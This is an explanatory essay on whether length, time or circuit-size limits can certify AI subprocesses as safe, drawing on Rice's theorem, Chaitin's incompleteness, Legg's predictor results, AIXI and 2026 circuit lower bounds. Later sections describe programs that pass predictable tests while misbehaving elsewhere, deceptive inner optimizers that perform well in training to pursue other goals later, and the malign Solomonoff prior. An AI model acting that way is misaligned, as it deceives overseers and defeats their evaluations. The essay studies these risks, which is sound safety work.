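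Without a time limit, we can confirm that a program is harmful by running it on all possible inputs in rotation until it causes harm. To certify a program, we have to confirm that it is safe, and no procedure can do that for every safe program, even if it may run forever on the unsafe ones. If one could, we would apply it to r while also running q on w. Either q would halt or the procedure would confirm that r was safe, so we would have solved the halting problem.

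Every sound certificate therefore misses some safe programs, but it can still be useful. A commenter on the forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* gives the example of Coq, the proof checker that bbchallenge used. Coq is also a programming language, and its rules ensure that every program it accepts will halt, but they also exclude some programs that would halt.

A perfect test exists for any finite set of programs, because a table of the right answers counts as one. The programs of up to n bits form a finite set, but a perfect test for them cannot be much shorter than n bits. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that defeats a given test. The program contains a copy of the test, runs it on its own text and then does the opposite of what the test predicts. It is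 only a fixed number of bits longer than the test, so if the test is much shorter than n bits, the program falls within the n-bit limit and the test either gets it wrong or never answers.

Roughly n bits are also enough. Let k be the number of programs of up to n bits that ever emit something harmful. Writing k down takes at most n + 1 bits. A test with k built in can run all these programs in rotation until k of them have emitted something harmful, and the rest must be safe. A perfect test for thousand-bit programs might therefore fit in a couple of thousand bits. But nobody knows k, and the test's running time would be comparable to the busy beaver numbers.

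Designers can also avoid the problem of arbitrary programs by accepting only those that come with a proof of safety. A computer can check the proof, so the hard part is finding one. Designers who use this method have to reject any safe program that lacks a proof.

### Padding

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a program's length, which is syntactic and easy to measure, but a length test is very crude because any program can be padded with instructions that do nothing. Every function therefore has infinitely many programs, and a test that passes only programs under n bits rejects infinitely many of them for every harmless function, even the one that always outputs 0. A compiler could make a harmless subprocess exceed the limit just by rearranging its code.

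Padding cannot help a harmful program pass, so it doesn't make the test unsound. But changing the test to ignore padding would make it undecidable. The test would then have to measure the shortest program that computes the same function, as description length does. Whether that program is under n bits is a nontrivial property of the function, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide it for every program.

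No program can compute the description length of every string, either. Suppose a program K could, and K is a million bits long. We could then write a program that goes through all strings in order, measures each one with K, and prints the first whose description length is at least two million bits. Such strings exist, because only finitely many programs are shorter than that. The extra code might take a few hundred bits, so a program of little more than a million bits would print a string whose description length is at least two million. This is a contradiction, so K cannot exist.

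Upper bounds are much easier to find. If you compress a file, the compressed version and the decompressor together form a program that produces the original, so their combined length is an upper bound on the file's description length. You can keep looking for shorter programs, but you can't in general know when you have found the shortest.

Compression can also allow a length certificate to cover a long subprocess. If engineers can compress the subprocess to well under n₀, the length of the shortest harmful program, then a program that unpacks and runs it is also shorter than n₀ and therefore harmless. This program does everything the subprocess does, so the subprocess is safe too, provided that the time limit T allows enough time for unpacking. Engineers would still need to find a lower bound on n₀.

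### Chaitin's incompleteness theorem

Let F be a consistent formal theory, such as ZFC set theory, whose proofs a computer can check and which can verify the result of any finite computation. Chaitin's theorem states that there is a constant L, which depends on F and on the universal machine U, such that F cannot prove

C_U(x) > L

for any string x.

To see why, consider a program S that lists all the proofs in F, one after another, until it finds a proof that some string x has C_U(x) > L. It then prints x and halts. S consists of a proof checker and some other fixed code, c bits in all, plus the number L, which takes about 2 log₂ L bits if we also mark where the number ends. The logarithm grows slowly, so we can choose L large enough that

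c + 2 log₂ L < L

Suppose F could prove a statement of this kind. S would then find a proof and print x. But S is shorter than L bits, so C_U(x) is less than L and the statement is false. F could also prove this from the steps of S's run, so it would prove both that C_U(x) exceeds L and that it doesn't, which is impossible if F is consistent.

L is mostly the length of a proof checker. The 215-state machine that searches for contradictions in a theory related to ZFC fits in about 520 bytes, or a little over 4,000 bits. A program that also defines description length would be longer, but L for ZFC is probably at most about 10,000 bits on a reasonable machine.

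Nearly all long strings have a description length above L. Suppose L is 10,000 and you flip a coin 20,000 times. The chance that any program of up to 10,000 bits can print your sequence is less than 1 in 2^9999, because there are so few such programs compared with sequences. You can therefore be practically certain that your sequence has a description length above L, but ZFC can't prove it for your sequence or any other.

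### "No program under n bits can produce this"

Suppose a dangerous output x is working code for breaking into a bank, and the argument for a subprocess's safety is that no program under n bits can produce x, so C_U(x) is at least n. If n is greater than L, F cannot prove this, however intricate x is. Adding axioms raises the limit only by roughly the number of bits it takes to state them.

A similar argument applies to harm in general. Suppose F could prove that a program g is harmful and that no program under n bits is. A short program could search for such a proof, read off g and run it. This program would do everything g does, so it would be harmful too, but it would be only about c′ + 2 log₂ n bits long for some constant c′. For large enough n, this length is less than n, which contradicts the proof. Therefore, if F proves only true statements and can prove even one program harmful,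 it cannot prove that n₀ is much larger than the length of a proof checker.

So without a time limit, no proof can justify a length limit above perhaps a kilobyte or two, even if the true value of n₀ is far higher. This obstacle is more general than the difficulty of checking programs one by one.

A time limit removes this obstacle. The program that searches for g might run longer than the age of the universe before doing anything harmful. "No program under n bits outputs x within T steps" is a claim about finitely many finite runs, so if it is true, F can prove it, at worst by checking every run. Chaitin's theorem therefore doesn't limit what we can prove about the n₀ defined earlier, which assumed a time limit and a simulable environment. We would still need to find a proof short enough to be practical.

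### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) give the best-known application of these ideas to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They model a superintelligent machine as a program R whose input D is the state of the world. Containing it requires a procedure that blocks R when running it on D would harm humans and allows it otherwise. They prove that no such procedure works for every R and D, using essentially the same construction as above. Their program HaltHarm runs an arbitrary Turing machine and, if it halts, harms humans.

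To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate a universal Turing machine and that D can include any input to one. They acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted classes of programs, but think this won't help, because a machine that tackles epidemics or poverty will need a Turing-complete language and the whole world as its input.

Their strict definition of containment requires the procedure to allow every harmless run, so a system that blocked anything it was unsure about would not count, even if it never let any harm through. They conclude that in the best case we will have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". But this conclusion doesn't apply to a certificate, which errs only by withholding approval.

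The following month, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge pointed out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers care about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER adds that engineers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. Roman Yampolskiy, who is pessimistic about controlling advanced AI, had already written in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof in an earlier version of the paper CSER was answering works "only for arbitrary programs".

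CSER is right about the logic, but its reply applies better to programs that people write than to subprocesses that a search finds. It says that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. That may be true of people, but a systematic search found Antihydra, the 6-state machine that nobody can prove runs forever, without anyone designing it. Training selects for good performance, so it is probably less likely than blind enumeration to produce a program so hard to predict. Still, an engineer who wrote a routine usually has some idea of why it works, which a proof can start from, and nobody has such an idea for a routine that training produced.

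The 2021 theorem still affects size-limited subprocesses if their inputs can be arbitrarily long. HaltHarm is a single short program, yet no algorithm can decide, for every input, whether that input will make it do harm. Limiting program length doesn't avoid this problem, because a universal machine takes only 23 bytes. The two remedies are to limit input length too, or to certify only programs that are safe on every input, which excludes HaltHarm.

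### Building from parts that halt

Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI, and conclude that safety should come from how engineers build the system. They propose starting with a finite set of components that provably have some desired property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it. This method can produce infinitely many systems, all of which have the property.

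Melo and colleagues' main example is halting. A layer of an ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of steps, so a stack of layers does too, and it always halts. If the input has b bits, one could in principle run the network on all 2^b inputs and use a "judge" function to check whether each output is acceptable. It takes less computation to run the judge alongside the network and replace any rejected output with a harmless default. But an agent that calls a language model in a loop might run forever even if the model always finishes its answer, so Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that eventually forces the whole system to stop.

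These guarantees are only as reliable as the judge, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty. Halting is also unusually easy to preserve when routines are combined. If two routines always halt, running one after the other always halts, but two harmless routines can be harmful together. For example, encrypting files and deleting old keys are both ordinary tasks, but doing one after the other can destroy the data. Melo and colleagues also say that halting doesn't make a system aligned, only possible to check. For a size-limited subprocess, forced halting supplies the time limit that Chaitin's theorem showed to be important.

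Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that this only moves the problem, because exhaustive search can check a single finite system, but a general AI needs a guarantee that covers every finite system it might become. The objection relies on Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which shows that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. The proof represents a Turing machine's run as a grid of time steps and tape cells. It then constructs a logical sentence that describes a complete halting run, and some finite grid satisfies this sentence exactly when the machine halts.

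This theorem requires that there be no limit on the size of the structures. Only finitely many structures exist up to any fixed size, apart from relabelling, so a size limit removes the difficulty. Gumbau Mezquita also notes that properties such as having at most 100 states are decidable and outside Rice's theorem.

### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no test of alignment can be sound, complete and fast, where fast means that its running time grows no faster than some power of the system's size. For Turing-complete systems, this follows from Rice's theorem. As Agarwal notes, deployed language models are not strictly Turing-complete, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision. For them, the argument relies on a result that verifying neural networks is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm for it can be always right and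 always fast unless P = NP.

NP-hardness describes how the worst case gets harder as networks grow, so it implies nothing about networks below a fixed size. Agarwal says exact verification is practical for moderately sized components, such as embedded controllers. This is a good reason to prefer small subprocesses, even without a theorem that small ones are safe.

Despite its title, the paper allows for certificates in the sense used here, because it shows that a test can have any two of the three properties, and a certificate can give up completeness. In one experiment, Agarwal trained a network with 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region of inputs. A standard method then passed whole ranges of inputs through the layers at once to compute a guaranteed lower bound on the output. It made no false certifications, and it certified areas of up to 49% of the region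 but returned "inconclusive" for areas of 64% or more.

Agarwal's second theorem is that no sound, fast test can be complete, because a test can try only a limited number of inputs and a bad system might differ from a good one only on the others. But the proof assumes that trying inputs is the only way to learn about a system. In Agarwal's own example, a classifier outputs 1 when its input is above a threshold θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Trying inputs below 0.04 and above 0.06 will never distinguish a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06, but a test that can read the program can look up θ.

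### Passing the tests and misbehaving elsewhere

Gumbau Mezquita proves a related result about systems that change over time. For any testing scheme that follows a fixed plan and tries finitely many inputs in each round, some sequence of programs passes every round but misbehaves on other inputs. A length limit would not exclude these programs, because cheating on a predictable test takes little extra code. An instruction to behave well on the first t inputs adds only about log₂ t bits, or 20 bits for a million tests.

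Length is much more useful if the tests are random. Consider all the programs under 1,000 bits that misbehave on at least one input in a thousand. Each one passes m random tests with probability at most 0.999^m, and there are fewer than 2^1000 of them, so the chance that any of them passes every test is less than

2^1000 × 0.999^m

With about 707,000 tests, the chance that any program under 1,000 bits passes them all but misbehaves on at least one in a thousand inputs of the same kind is below one in a million. If a search returns a program of that size that passes every test, the program therefore almost certainly misbehaves on fewer than one in a thousand such inputs, even if the search used the tests to look for a program that passes them but misbehaves elsewhere.

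That guarantee comes from a length limit and doesn't require anyone to know n₀. However, it is weaker than a certificate's, because the program could still do something terrible on one input in a million, and real inputs may differ from the tests.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita's other main theorem is that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether self-modification will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. Self-modification here is a rule Φ that turns each program into its next version. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "Φ leaves this program's status unchanged". For this property to be semantic, Φ has to treat any two programs with the same behaviour alike. That is a strong assumption, since real self-modification edits code, and the same edit can affect two such programs differently.

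Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can certify a system's lasting safety only once the system's behaviour has stopped changing. On this argument, adding a second AI as supervisor doesn't help, because anything able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI that needed auditing.

A length check has neither problem. Measuring the hundredth version of a program is as easy as measuring the first, and it takes no intelligence. If something outside the program's control blocks every version over the limit, every version that runs belongs to the same finite set. If a short program receives no outside input, its original certificate still covers it after it rewrites itself, because whatever its later versions do is part of what the original program does. That no longer holds if the program can read outside data, since it can then copy what it reads into its next version.

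## Does dangerous competence require a large program?

Checking programs one at a time stops being practical at around ten bytes, so a higher limit needs an argument that covers many programs at once. One possible argument is that a subprocess can't bring about results across varied situations without predicting, at least roughly, what its outputs will lead to. If good prediction takes a long program, short programs can't be very dangerous. Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) proves a theorem that seems to support this argument.

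### Legg's theorem

In Legg's paper, a predictor is a program that reads the beginning of an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next symbol. It can use unlimited time, memory and data. It learns the sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. The complexity of a sequence is its description length, and K(p) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses as the predictor p.

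Learning a single sequence is easy, because a predictor can simply contain the program that prints it. Legg asked how long a predictor must be to learn *every* sequence of complexity up to n. The theorem is that any such predictor has

K(p) ≥ n − c

where c is a constant that depends on neither p nor n.

To prove this, take any predictor p and build a sequence that contradicts it at every step. The first symbol is the opposite of p's first guess, the second is the opposite of what p guesses after seeing the first, and so on:

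x_{k+1} = 1 − p(x_1 … x_k)

For example, suppose p first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last symbol will repeat. The sequence is then 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., and p gets every symbol of this very simple pattern wrong.

A program can print the contradicting sequence using a copy of p and a few instructions that run p, flip its prediction and feed the result back in. The sequence's complexity is therefore at most K(p) + c. If p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must have complexity above n, because p never learns it. Therefore K(p) + c is greater than n.

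The bound is nearly exact, because Legg also describes a predictor of about n + 2 log₂ n bits that learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It stores the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. It runs all programs of up to n bits until that many have printed enough symbols, then predicts the next symbol using one whose output matches the data so far. Nobody can write this predictor down for large n, because the stored number is unknown.

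Randomizing the predictor p doesn't help. The program that prints the sequence can estimate which symbol p is less likely to guess and print that one, so p does no better than a coin flip. The theorem also holds when time and memory are limited, because flipping a bit takes almost no computation. A predictor that takes a million steps per guess fails on a sequence that takes barely more than a million steps per symbol to generate.

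Legg argues that the result extends to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict which actions will be rewarded. The same construction also applies to them directly, because an environment can run a copy of the agent to compute its next action and then reward only some other action.

Every predictor under 5,000 bits fails to learn some sequence whose complexity is not much more than 5,000 bits. Length alone guarantees this, so we know it without running any of the predictors.

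### What a short predictor can still learn

The guarantee is much weaker than it sounds, because a program can fail on one sequence contrived against it and still be dangerous. The guarantee would protect people only if something in the world ran a copy of the subprocess and always did the opposite of what the copy predicted. A program that could forecast markets, traffic and people's replies to its messages would be dangerous even if it failed on that one sequence. If human brains are computable, each person also has a sequence they can't predict, and people can still cause harm.

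Legg also proved a contrasting lemma, that some very simple predictors can learn arbitrarily complex sequences. For example, a sequence of a million coin flips followed by 0s forever almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, but a predictor that always guesses 0 learns it, because it makes no mistakes after the flips end. This example is rather trivial, but Legg notes that slightly more sophisticated predictors can learn any repeating string, however long and random the repeated part is.

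Another of Legg's results weakens the case for a size limit even more. One fixed, short predictor learns every sequence that some program can print with the n-th symbol appearing within 2^n steps, even if a finite number of early symbols take longer. After seeing n symbols, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. It discards those whose output doesn't match the data, then predicts the next symbol printed by the first remaining program in a fixed order. If some program prints the sequence quickly enough, the predictor eventually settles on such a program and makes no more mistakes.

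This covers any sequence that a real computer could keep producing at a steady rate. The sequences that only long predictors can learn are, in Legg's words, "practically impossible to compute". So the theorem rules out short programs only for tasks that will never arise in practice.

The short predictor is too slow to be practical, though. It needs about 2^(2n+2) steps to make a guess after seeing n symbols. A computer performing 10^18 steps per second would take about 5 seconds to guess after 30 symbols and about 160,000 years after 50. Legg's results also don't cover how many mistakes a predictor makes before it learns.

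### General agents in a page of code

Short programs can choose actions as well as make predictions, at least in theory. The standard example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It builds on Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which considers every program that fits the data so far (some of which may contain agents of their own) and gives a program q of length |q| the weight 2^(−|q|). Short explanations therefore count for much more than long ones. AIXI treats each program as a possible environment and scores a plan π by

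V(π) = Σ_q 2^(−|q|) R(q, π)

where R(q, π) is the total reward that π would earn if q were the true environment. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes what happens, and calculates again.

No computer can run AIXI, because the sum covers infinitely many programs and nobody can decide which of them ever produce an answer. Hutter therefore defined a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of up to l bits that take up to t steps per decision. Each candidate outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl first searches for candidates it can prove never overestimate their reward. In each round, it runs those candidates and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

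Informal estimates of the length of AIXItl range from one page of code to about 300 lines, or roughly 10 kilobytes. The program stores the limit l only as a number, so raising l from a thousand bits to a million adds perhaps 20 bits to the program's length. AIXItl would do anything that increased its reward, including things that hurt people, even though it has no instructions for doing harm. So with unlimited running time, the length n₀ of the shortest harmful program is probably at most about 80,000 bits.

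Again, this program is harmless in practice because it takes too long to run. AIXItl needs about t × 2^l steps per decision. Even if t were a single step and l were only 100 bits, which is too short for a routine that sorts a list, each decision would take about 40,000 years at 10^18 steps per second.

Joel Veness and colleagues built a runnable version, MC-AIXI. It replaces the set of all programs with a family of much simpler models, which predict the next symbol from the last few. It estimates the value of plans by random sampling. It learned to play noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker, and a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze. One implementation compiles to 3 megabytes, mostly because of its mathematical libraries.

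A person who experimented with MC-AIXI concluded that even a century of hardware improvements would not enable it to tell two faces apart in photographs. One of its developers replied that more computing power would help significantly, but agreed about images. With a realistic amount of data, the program can exploit only very simple patterns, and otherwise does little better than learning by rote. MC-AIXI thus gave up most of AIXI's generality for speed. This shows that its particular shortcut was too crude, not that a fast and general program has to be long.

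### Length against running time

A question on an online forum expressed this trade-off as a single function, k(x, y), which is the length of the shortest program that reaches at least intelligence level x using at most y steps of computation. Intelligence here is measured by how well a program achieves its goals on average across many possible environments, with simple environments weighted more heavily.

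The function never decreases as x increases and never increases as y increases. Suppose harmful agency requires a level of at least x. Then every program that does harm within the time limit T has at least k(x, T) bits, so a lower bound on k(x, T) would also be a lower bound on n₀ and would justify a size limit.

AIXItl suggests that with unlimited time, k is at most tens of thousands of bits, even for very high levels of intelligence. With very little time, a program can't search and needs most of its answers prepared, so it may have to be enormous. Trained networks give upper bounds on k for running times in between. For example, a language model with 100 billion 16-bit weights takes up 1.6 trillion bits. A much shorter program might do the same work at the same speed, but nobody knows how much shorter.

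Legg's theorem barely helps establish lower bounds on k. An agent's score is an average in which an environment of complexity m has a weight of about 2^(−m). The environment where a 5,000-bit agent is guaranteed to fail has a complexity of slightly more than 5,000 bits, so that failure lowers the agent's score by only about one part in 2^5000.

k may also be lower than it looks. A program could list all other programs in order, give each one a limited time to solve hard problems whose answers are easy to check, and output the first that passes. The description length of whatever it finds is at most the length of the search code plus the tests. One informal estimate put that total at under a megabyte. The tests would have to be varied, or the search might return a routine that can only factor numbers.

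Testing whether a program is capable may well take less code than testing whether it also acts in people's interests. If so, the shortest capable program is shorter than the shortest one that is both capable and benevolent. A size limit would then exclude the benevolent programs first.

### Is description length a measure of capability?

Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence*, which contains the 400-bit civilization, argues that description length and capability are different things. Swallowing a bucket of random bits would greatly increase your description length without making you any better at mathematics. If a program runs an artificial evolution for a trillion years and prints out the best organism, that organism's description length will be hardly more than the program's, but it may be far more capable than anything in the first generation.

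The essay discusses a result about the halting problem that has the same form as Legg's theorem. A program can correctly determine whether each machine up to a certain size halts only if that size isn't much larger than the program's own. The result sets only a maximum, which real programs may fall far short of, so it doesn't show that a longer program can solve more cases. Yudkowsky writes that he "would drop dead of shock" if a 500-state machine could solve the halting problem for all machines with up to 50 states.

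A maximum is more useful for safety than it was in Yudkowsky's argument, because a size limit only has to show what short programs *cannot* do. But these maxima concern perfect performance on all problems up to some size. Harm doesn't require perfection, and a program can be extremely capable while falling far short of it.

A related dispute is whether a program can create something more complex than itself. A Twitter user called Anton argued that it can't, and that AI systems therefore can't repeatedly improve themselves. According to this argument, intelligence is the ability to predict the world, a more intelligent program must have a greater description length, and no program can output one with a greater description length than its own.

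The last step is nearly right. Suppose a program p outputs a program q without reading any outside data. We can write a program that runs p, takes the resulting q and runs it. This behaves exactly like q and is only slightly longer than p, so

K(q) ≤ K(p) + c

The post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* rejects the other premise, that better predictors must be more complex. An ideal reasoner can have a short description. A flawed one may make a different mistake in every situation, and listing those mistakes can take any number of bits. A commenter on the post gives the example of a ball thrown on the Moon. A program that uses the equation of a parabola is shorter and predicts better than one that stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them.

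Some commenters think Anton meant a program that is already the shortest one for its level of accuracy. Such a program can't output a better predictor that needs many more bits. But the programs people write are unlikely to be the shortest possible, so they could improve a lot without growing. A program can also improve by becoming faster, which description length doesn't measure.

A closed subprocess of 1,000 bits cannot create anything with a description length much above 1,000 bits, but that doesn't limit how capable its creations are. If the subprocess reads outside data, the limit on description length no longer holds.

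### Size limits as circuit lower bounds

Time was the main protection in all these examples, so it makes sense to look for a measure of size that includes it, such as circuit size. A Boolean circuit has no loops, so each gate works once per input, and the number of gates limits the total computation. A trained network of fixed size and precision is a Boolean circuit when it runs on digital hardware.

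To certify that no circuit with fewer than s gates can do a task, one has to prove a circuit lower bound, which complexity theorists have been trying to do for decades. Their most famous problem, P versus NP, asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. One such problem is finding 300 people on a social network who are all friends with each other. Lance Fortnow describes the difficulty in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. To prove that P and NP differ, one would have to show, among much else, that no set of neural network weights can solve a problem like this.

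It is easy to prove that *most* functions need huge circuits. Claude Shannon did so by counting. There are 2^(2^n) functions that turn n input bits into one output bit, because each of the 2^n inputs can have either answer. In a circuit with s gates, each gate is one of 16 types and takes its two inputs from the n input bits and the s gates, so there are at most

(16(n + s)²)^s

such circuits. With n = 20 and s = 30,000, this is less than 2^1,012,500, while there are 2^1,048,576 functions. Fewer than one function in 2^36,000 therefore has a circuit of that size. A more careful count, which *A Variant of the VC-dimension with Applications to Depth-3 Circuits* (2021) cites, shows that almost all functions need about 2^n/n gates. For 300 input bits, that is far more gates than there are atoms in the observable universe.

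Counting doesn't show whether any *particular* function is hard, and the known lower bounds for particular functions are tiny by comparison. The best ones at the start of 2026 were about 3.1n gates for circuits that can use any two-input gate and about 5n for those limited to AND, OR and NOT, according to *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026). For 3-SAT, a standard hard problem about satisfying logical formulas, the bound in *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) is about 2.4n. Most researchers believe that the number of gates 3-SAT requires grows faster than any power of n.

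These bounds come from a technique called gate elimination. Fixing an input bit at 0 or 1 makes some of the gates it feeds redundant. If it is always possible to remove at least three gates this way, and to repeat the step for nearly all n input bits, the circuit must have had at least about 3n gates. According to the 2021 paper, the method used for the record bound cannot reach 5n.

For an input of 10,000 bits, 3.1n is 31,000 gates. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes roughly 1,500 gates, so a circuit with fewer than 31,000 gates could do only about 20 multiplications, and any useful subprocess would need more than that.

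Lower bounds are also harder to prove for harmful agency than for the problems theorists usually study. A typical lower bound concerns one function with one right answer for each input. But many different functions count as harmful, and the certificate would have to show that none of them has a small circuit.

### The natural proofs barrier

Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich gave an explanation for this lack of progress in 1994. They noticed that most of the known proofs of circuit lower bounds identify some property of functions that meets three conditions:

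- No function with small circuits has the property.
- A reasonable fraction of all functions have it.
- One can check for it fairly quickly, given a function's complete table of answers.

They called such proofs natural. A test for such a property is a certificate in the sense used here, except that it certifies that a function is *hard*.

Cryptography gives a reason to think that no such test exists for general circuits. Cryptographers believe that some functions have small circuits but look random to anyone without the key. The test would classify a reasonable fraction of truly random functions as hard, but none of the cryptographic ones, so it could be used to distinguish the two kinds and break the cryptography. If the cryptography is secure, no natural proof can show that a problem needs circuits larger than every power of n.

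The barrier rules out only one way of proving such lower bounds. A proof can avoid it by using a property of a particular function that most functions lack.

### The proofs of 2026

In November 2026, AI systems proved several lower bounds that experts had thought were decades away. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI published computer-checked proofs of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P ≠ NP. The conjecture concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers. To calculate the permanent, one multiplies together one number from each row, with no two from the same column, and adds up the products for every possible choice. The determinant is the same except that half the terms have minus signs, which makes it easy to compute.

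Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n table requires 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) additions and multiplications, where Ω hides an unknown constant factor. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that OpenAI's bound has 5/4 instead of 4/3 and that the best known method takes about 2^n operations. Anthropic's bound eventually exceeds every power of n, but only slowly. If the hidden constant were 1, the bound for a 1,000 × 1,000 table would be about 3 million operations, or three per entry.

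Both proofs end with diagonalization, the technique of building something that differs from every item on a list. Legg's contradicting sequence is a simple example. Aaronson thinks diagonalization lets these proofs avoid the natural proofs barrier.

The VP ≠ VNP result doesn't give a bound for Boolean circuits, as Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026). An algebraic circuit can only add and multiply, while a Boolean circuit can also work on the individual bits of a number, so it may be much more powerful. Neural networks run on Boolean hardware, so the result doesn't limit what a small network can do.

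The same is true of a result that OpenAI published the next day. It shows that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, almost as many as the best known method uses. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had not expected a bound of this kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved a similar bound for Boolean circuits, according to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026).

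However, the matrix paper also contained a result that does apply to Boolean circuits. Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed it after publication, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*. It concerns element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the items in a list are different, and it is the first bound for a problem of this kind that grows faster than n. OpenAI's computer-checked proof covered a different type of network. Go Check Yourself, in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), added a computer-checked translation to Boolean circuits. For a list of 2^w items with 2w bits each, or n = 2w·2^w bits in all, a circuit needs more than

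(n·w^η − 3n)/4

gates, for some positive η and all sufficiently large w.

This result had been awaited for about fifty years, but it doesn't provide a usable size limit. The proof gives no value for η or for the minimum w. If η were 0.01, the formula would be negative until w exceeded 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47. The list would then need 2^w items, which is more than any list could hold.

Engineers could instead base a certificate on an unproved assumption that some problem is hard. For example, they might argue that a subprocess cannot crack a code because it would have to solve large 3-SAT problems in too few steps. The exponential-time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, was a popular assumption of this type. It held that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some positive c. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time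 Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI and then Anthropic disproved it in October with a faster algorithm. The conclusions that researchers drew from the hypothesis may still be true, but it no longer justifies them. A certificate that depended on it would also have lost its justification, possibly after years of use.

Experts disagree about how soon stronger bounds will come. Fortnow doesn't expect a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime "by man or machine". A commenter on his post replies that people could once have said the same of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, which mathematicians eventually proved even though they had to rule out every possible arrangement. Zamir suggested that a chance people would have put at 1% before the element distinctness result might now be 5%.

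A proof of P ≠ NP would show that every efficient algorithm fails on *some* inputs, but not that small subprocesses are harmless. Fortnow notes that neural networks might still work perfectly well on the problems people care about. A safety certificate would have to establish the much stronger claim that a small circuit fails on nearly all the inputs where success would be dangerous.

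## Does choosing the smallest or fastest solution keep out hidden agents?

Proving that a harmful agent can't fit below some size is very hard. It might be easier to keep the smallest or fastest program that does the job well enough, without setting a limit in advance. A hidden agent needs code for its own goals and time to think about them, but the smallest solution contains no code the job doesn't require.

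A size limit requires showing that every program below it is safe, whatever the program does, while this plan requires showing that the smallest program for each job is safe, however large it is. The plan's claim, if true, would cover a job whose smallest solution has a trillion gates, but not a program one gate larger than necessary. It can't be true of every job, since some jobs, such as flooding a valley, are harmful in themselves. At best it holds for jobs that a harmless program can do equally well.

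### Why the shortest program may be an agent

Choosing the shortest program probably does not keep out hidden agents. In the maze example, the shortest solution was a general path-finder. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) explains how a preference for short programs could go wrong. Some very short programs are powerful optimizers if they have enough time, so the shortest solution to a hard task may well be one of them. Many such optimizers would perform well in training whatever their goals were, because performing well gets them selected and lets them pursue those goals later. Most possible goals, especially the simplest, are not what the engineers wanted. An inner optimizer is deceptive if it performs well in training only because doing so serves some other goal.

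Hubinger made the comparison more explicit in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* Suppose a program consists of a model of the world, a planning routine and a goal. Any program that does a complicated job needs the first two. An honest program also has to store the goal the engineers intended, which might take 10,000 bits. A deceptive one can store any simple long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and work out from its model of the world that it should do what the engineers want for now. If the coin goal takes 100 bits, the deceptive program is 9,900 bits shorter.

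An honest program could also save space by storing a pointer to the part of its world model that describes what the engineers want. Hubinger thinks a reliable pointer would still take more bits than a simple goal, but doesn't know how many more. A gap of 10 bits might be easy to overcome by adjusting the training, while a gap of 10,000 bits might require a completely different method.

### Agents inside the Solomonoff prior

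A stranger version of this argument concerns the Solomonoff prior, which, like AIXI, weights each program q by 2^(−|q|). In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that this prior is malign, meaning that agents inside some of the programs would distort its predictions for their own ends.

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu (2020) describes an imaginary programming language called python^10. It is the same as Python, except that the programmer has to type every letter of code ten times. Text inside quotation marks is exempt, and Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as code. The shortest way to write nearly any program in python^10 is therefore to type each letter of exec ten times and put an ordinary Python program in quotes. If python^10 had a safety feature that Python lacked, the shortest programs would bypass it.

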